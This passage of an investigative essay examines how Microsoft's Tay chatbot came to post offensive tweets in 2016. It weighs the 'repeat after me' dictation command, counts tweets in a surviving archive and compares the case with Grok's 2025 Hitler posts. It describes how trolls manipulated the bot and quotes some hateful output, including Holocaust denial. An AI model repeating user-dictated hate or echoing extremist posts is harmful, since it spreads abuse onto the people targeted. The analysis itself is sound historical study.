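The best-known collection of such rules belongs to ALICE, the Artificial Linguistic Internet Computer Entity, a free chatbot that other programmers could copy and adapt. Thomas found a set of ALICE rules online, descended from a September 2001 version, with entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Tay used ALICE's library or a similar one, and that Microsoft had failed to remove the old rule.

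Thomas's own test weakens the inference. In the file he found, the reply to "repeat after me" told the user to have a conversation and "not play word games". When he typed the phrase into a working version of ALICE, it replied with three dots. Only "repeat this" made ALICE return his words, and it did so at once, whereas Tay first agreed and then waited for another message. Thomas can be right only if Microsoft used a different version of the rules or rewrote this one.

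The resemblance is also weak evidence by itself, because Microsoft's programmers could easily have written their own rule for repeating a user's words. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong. Ottenheimer nonetheless called Thomas's findings "scientific proof" that "AI was not compromised".

Thomas overreached as well when he titled his next post, on 27 March, "Microsoft's Tay has no AI". Even if a hand-written rule handled one command, Tay could have produced its other tweets in another way, and he had already described the Gervais reply as typical of language-generating software.

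The command may instead have been a deliberate feature. BuzzFeed News called it a game, and if "(to copy and paste)" was Tay's wording and not added by Ottenheimer, it reads like a joke somebody wrote for the game. In that case, Microsoft's mistake was to let users play it in public with any text. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* leaves open whether Microsoft built the command in or Tay learned it. Thomas asked the anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay whether it had used ALICE, but no answer survives on his blog.

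## April 2016 to 2026: the missing record and the retellings

A researcher would need both Tay's roughly 96,000 tweets and the messages it was answering to work out what share of its offensive tweets users had dictated. Nobody outside Microsoft and Twitter seems to have had both. Tay came back only once, when Microsoft accidentally released it during a test on 30 March 2016. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) described it talking to itself in a loop, with a tweet about drugs but no racism.

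### The search for an archive

In mid-April, Lisa Heinz, a doctoral student in mass communication at Ohio University, asked the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers whether anyone had saved Tay's tweets and the messages sent to it (Heinz, 2016, *TayTweets Dataset?*). She had not set up her own collection software in time. One member, Cory Salveson, pointed her to the Internet Archive's snapshots of Tay's page, which began on 24 March. Heinz replied that screenshots and news articles would contain the most inflammatory tweets but only "a fraction of a fraction" of the total.

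Stuart Shulman, the founder of Texifter, then searched for tweets from 23 and 24 March. He found none from Tay's account and about 122,000 from other people that mentioned it. Shulman supposed that Microsoft had deleted everything, but Heinz had already noted that the account was now private, which might also have kept its tweets out of the search.

A researcher could have searched the 122,000 mentions for "repeat after me" and read what each user sent next. That would have shown how often people tried the command, though not how often Tay obeyed. Some of the mentions must have been remarks about Tay, not messages to it. Such a search became easier in January 2021, when Twitter opened its whole archive of public tweets to researchers, as The Next Web's *It’s time to use all of Twitter’s archives to teach AI* (2021) reported. Nobody seems to have published a count.

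### 1,500 tweets from one evening

The closest thing to a public archive is *TayAITweets*, the Hugging Face dataset that supplied the evening tweets quoted earlier. Honkware uploaded it without saying where the tweets came from, and its 28-byte description is just long enough for a tag naming the licence. Hugging Face lists the dataset as containing between 1,000 and 10,000 tweets. The file's size, 563 kB, suggests about 3,000, or roughly 3% of what Tay posted.

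The contents look genuine. A tweet about a "fantastic piece of art" has the same words and recipient as one Snopes embedded in March 2016. The contents also include a joke that Fortune (2016) quoted on launch day, in which Tay calls "a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab" its parents. Fortune had published the joke by 2:46 pm, and Tay sent it to two more people at 9:38 and 9:48 pm New York time, so Tay was still using this stock line unchanged after at least seven hours of trolling.

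The table below covers 1,500 of the archived tweets. "Stock lines" means three easily recognised types: invitations to private messages (142), requests for photos (77), and lines with the day's hashtags, #WednesdayWisdom and #NationalPuppyDay (83). "Friendly" means Tay thanked or complimented someone or expressed affection in words outside those three types. That category involves some judgement, so another reader might count a few more or fewer.

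| New York time, 23 March | Tweets | Stock lines | Friendly | About Hitler, Nazis or Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:38 to 9:40 pm | 400 | 69 | 18 | 0 |
| 9:46 to 9:51 pm | 800 | 144 | 52 | 0 |
| 10:03 to 10:46 pm, plus the sign-off | 300 | 89 | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 302 | 89 | 0 |

A fifth of the tweets are stock lines, not counting repeated photo captions and repeated ways of dodging a question. Most of the rest are scraps of chat such as "i'm on playstation". A few are nasty. Two refer to the recipient as black or African, though they are hard to interpret without the thread, and one includes "kys", short for "kill yourself". Others are ordinary insults, such as "hopeless fool".

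Trolls were certainly talking to Tay during these minutes. The recipients of its tweets include @MacreadyKurt, who had reportedly discovered the "repeat after me" command, and @pinchicagoo, who used it to dictate an anti-Semitic remark. Another account's name contained the initials of a neo-Nazi slogan calling for genocide. Tay sent that user two condemnations of terrorism and violence within 34 seconds, then invited the user to continue in private messages.

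About 50 minutes after tweeting "i just hate everybody", Tay told someone "i don't dislike anybody". It tweeted "i love feminism now" at 10:45 pm, 56 minutes before its tweet wishing death on feminists.

"Humans are super cool" is not among the 1,500 tweets, because Tay sent it in the morning and these are all from the evening. It would fit in with the stock lines, several of which mention "humans" in the same chirpy tone, but it is not known whether it was one of them.

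### What could be missing

If the 1,500 tweets were a random sample, the zeros in the last column would be informative. Suppose that a share *p* of Tay's tweets were about Hitler, Nazis or Jews. The chance of finding none in 1,500 would be (1 − *p*)^1500, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 0.2%. Such tweets would then probably have numbered fewer than 200 out of 96,000. (Even 200 would have been plenty for every newspaper and every screenshot.)

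But the sample is far from random. It covers about 50 minutes of a 16-hour day, and none of the pairing's four tweets was posted in those minutes. The archive jumps from 10:46 pm to the sign-off at 12:20 am, skipping the period in which Tay posted the tweets about feminists and Hitler. It also thins out before the jump. Between 9:46 and 9:49 pm it has about 250 tweets a minute, and after 10:03 pm only seven.

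Tay may have slowed down, the collector may have missed tweets, or Microsoft may have deleted them. The archive includes the sign-off, so somebody was still collecting after Tay went offline, and by then Microsoft had probably been removing tweets for at least an hour and a half. If the collector copied Tay's page after the worst tweets had been removed, the clean result reflects Microsoft's deletions as much as Tay's behaviour.

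Another 49 of the tweets consist only of a link to a picture, and a text search would miss any offensive captions on those pictures.

The archive also lacks the messages Tay was answering, so a dictated tweet in it would look like any other. Eight tweets suggest that people tried the command. Six contain the words "repeat after me", and in the other two Tay asks "what the hell should i repeat?" But the phrase "I will do my best (to copy and paste)", which Ottenheimer says came before a dictated tweet, never appears. Perhaps Tay was rarely obeying the command by then, or Microsoft had deleted those exchanges. If Microsoft had disabled the command by 9:38 pm, nobody could have dictated the last two tweets in the pairing, but there is no other evidence that it had.

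### "heard ppl saying"

In 14 of the 1,500 tweets in the archive, Tay attributes a remark, often about politics, to other people or to something it has seen. Examples are "heard ppl saying go trump" and "ben carson all the way -- that's what I saw on some website". The same attributions recur with different remarks, so they look like templates written by Microsoft's staff, with a gap for the software to fill.

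The words that filled the gap often fit poorly. One tweet reads "heard ppl saying i'm reporting this", and another "I hear ppl say and his iwn campaign all the time". The misspelling of "own" suggests that a person typed the phrase somewhere and Tay's software picked it up. This supports Kristian Hammond's idea that Tay recorded and reassembled strings of other people's words.

An annoyed user could have written "i'm reporting this" to Tay that afternoon, but the phrase could equally have come from the public data Microsoft had collected before the launch. Without the original message, no one can tell which, so the phrase does not show that Tay learned from the trolls.

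Tay's own statements about learning don't help explain how it worked. Of the 1,500 tweets, 44 say that it learns from people, for example "Talking with humans is my only way to learn #WednesdayWisdom", and all 44 are copies of four stock lines. A reader who saw one in a screenshot might take it for an admission of how Tay worked, but it was a reworded version of the website's slogan.

### How later accounts used Tay

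The story that Tay started out innocent and was then corrupted affected even which harmless tweets writers chose. Snopes wrote that things seemed fine "for a little while" before the experiment "went bad fast", and illustrated the good period with the "fantastic piece of art" tweet. According to the archive, Tay sent that tweet at 10:13 pm, near the end of its run. By then Tay had been online for 14 hours, and the instructions for dictating tweets to it had been on /pol/ for more than two.

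IEEE Spectrum told the story in the same order in 2019. In its account, Tay first exchanged harmless banter and "lame jokes" with its followers, and the trouble started "after only a few hours". The worst known tweets did come late, but Tay was still posting banter and lame jokes alongside the offensive tweets late in the evening. IEEE Spectrum also wrote that Tay was meant to discover patterns of language in its conversations and imitate them. That may have been the plan, but the surviving tweets don't show it happening within the day.

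In 2021 The Next Web summarized the episode in two sentences, saying that Tay "fed off people's replies" and that "within hours, the bot turned racist". It called this a classic lesson in why training an AI on social media is a bad idea. The Verge had drawn much the same lesson on 24 March 2016, when it called Tay a "robot parrot" and adapted the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out".

Tay is a poor example of this lesson, though the lesson may be sound. A bot trained on text free of abuse would still post abuse if anyone could order it to repeat a sentence. The lesson fits some of the generated replies better, such as the one about Ricky Gervais, if Thomas was right that Tay assembled it from text Microsoft had started with. In that case the fault lay in data chosen before the launch rather than in corruption by Twitter users.

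A May 2024 version of Wikipedia's article discusses the "repeat after me" command. It also quotes the journalist Madhumita Murgia, who thought the bigger issue was that Tay was "artificial intelligence at its very worst". That description is hard to defend for the dictated tweets, because repeating text on request takes hardly any intelligence. It makes more sense for Tay's answer about the Holocaust, "it was made up", which nobody dictated.

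*Talking to Bots* (2016), an early academic article by Gina Neff and Peter Nagy, also took for granted that Tay learned from its interactions with Twitter users. The article examines what people said about Tay and how much responsibility they gave it for its actions. Who wrote a given tweet hardly matters for that purpose, and the article is good evidence of what the public believed, but not of how the software worked.

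Tay was in the news again in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts on X, formerly Twitter. Both bots had answered strangers on the same platform, some of whom were goading them, and both companies apologised. xAI gave a more specific explanation than Microsoft ever had. It said that a change to the code around Grok's language model, live for 16 hours, had made the bot too ready to follow users' posts, including extremist ones. It also published the instructions it held responsible, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

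Grok composed its posts, so they most resemble Tay's generated replies, especially those in which Tay agreed with whatever a user had just suggested. They have little in common with the tweets Tay produced through the "repeat after me" command. Calling Grok a repeat of Tay therefore assumes that Tay also composed its Hitler tweets, but nobody has shown that it composed the one paired with "humans are super cool".
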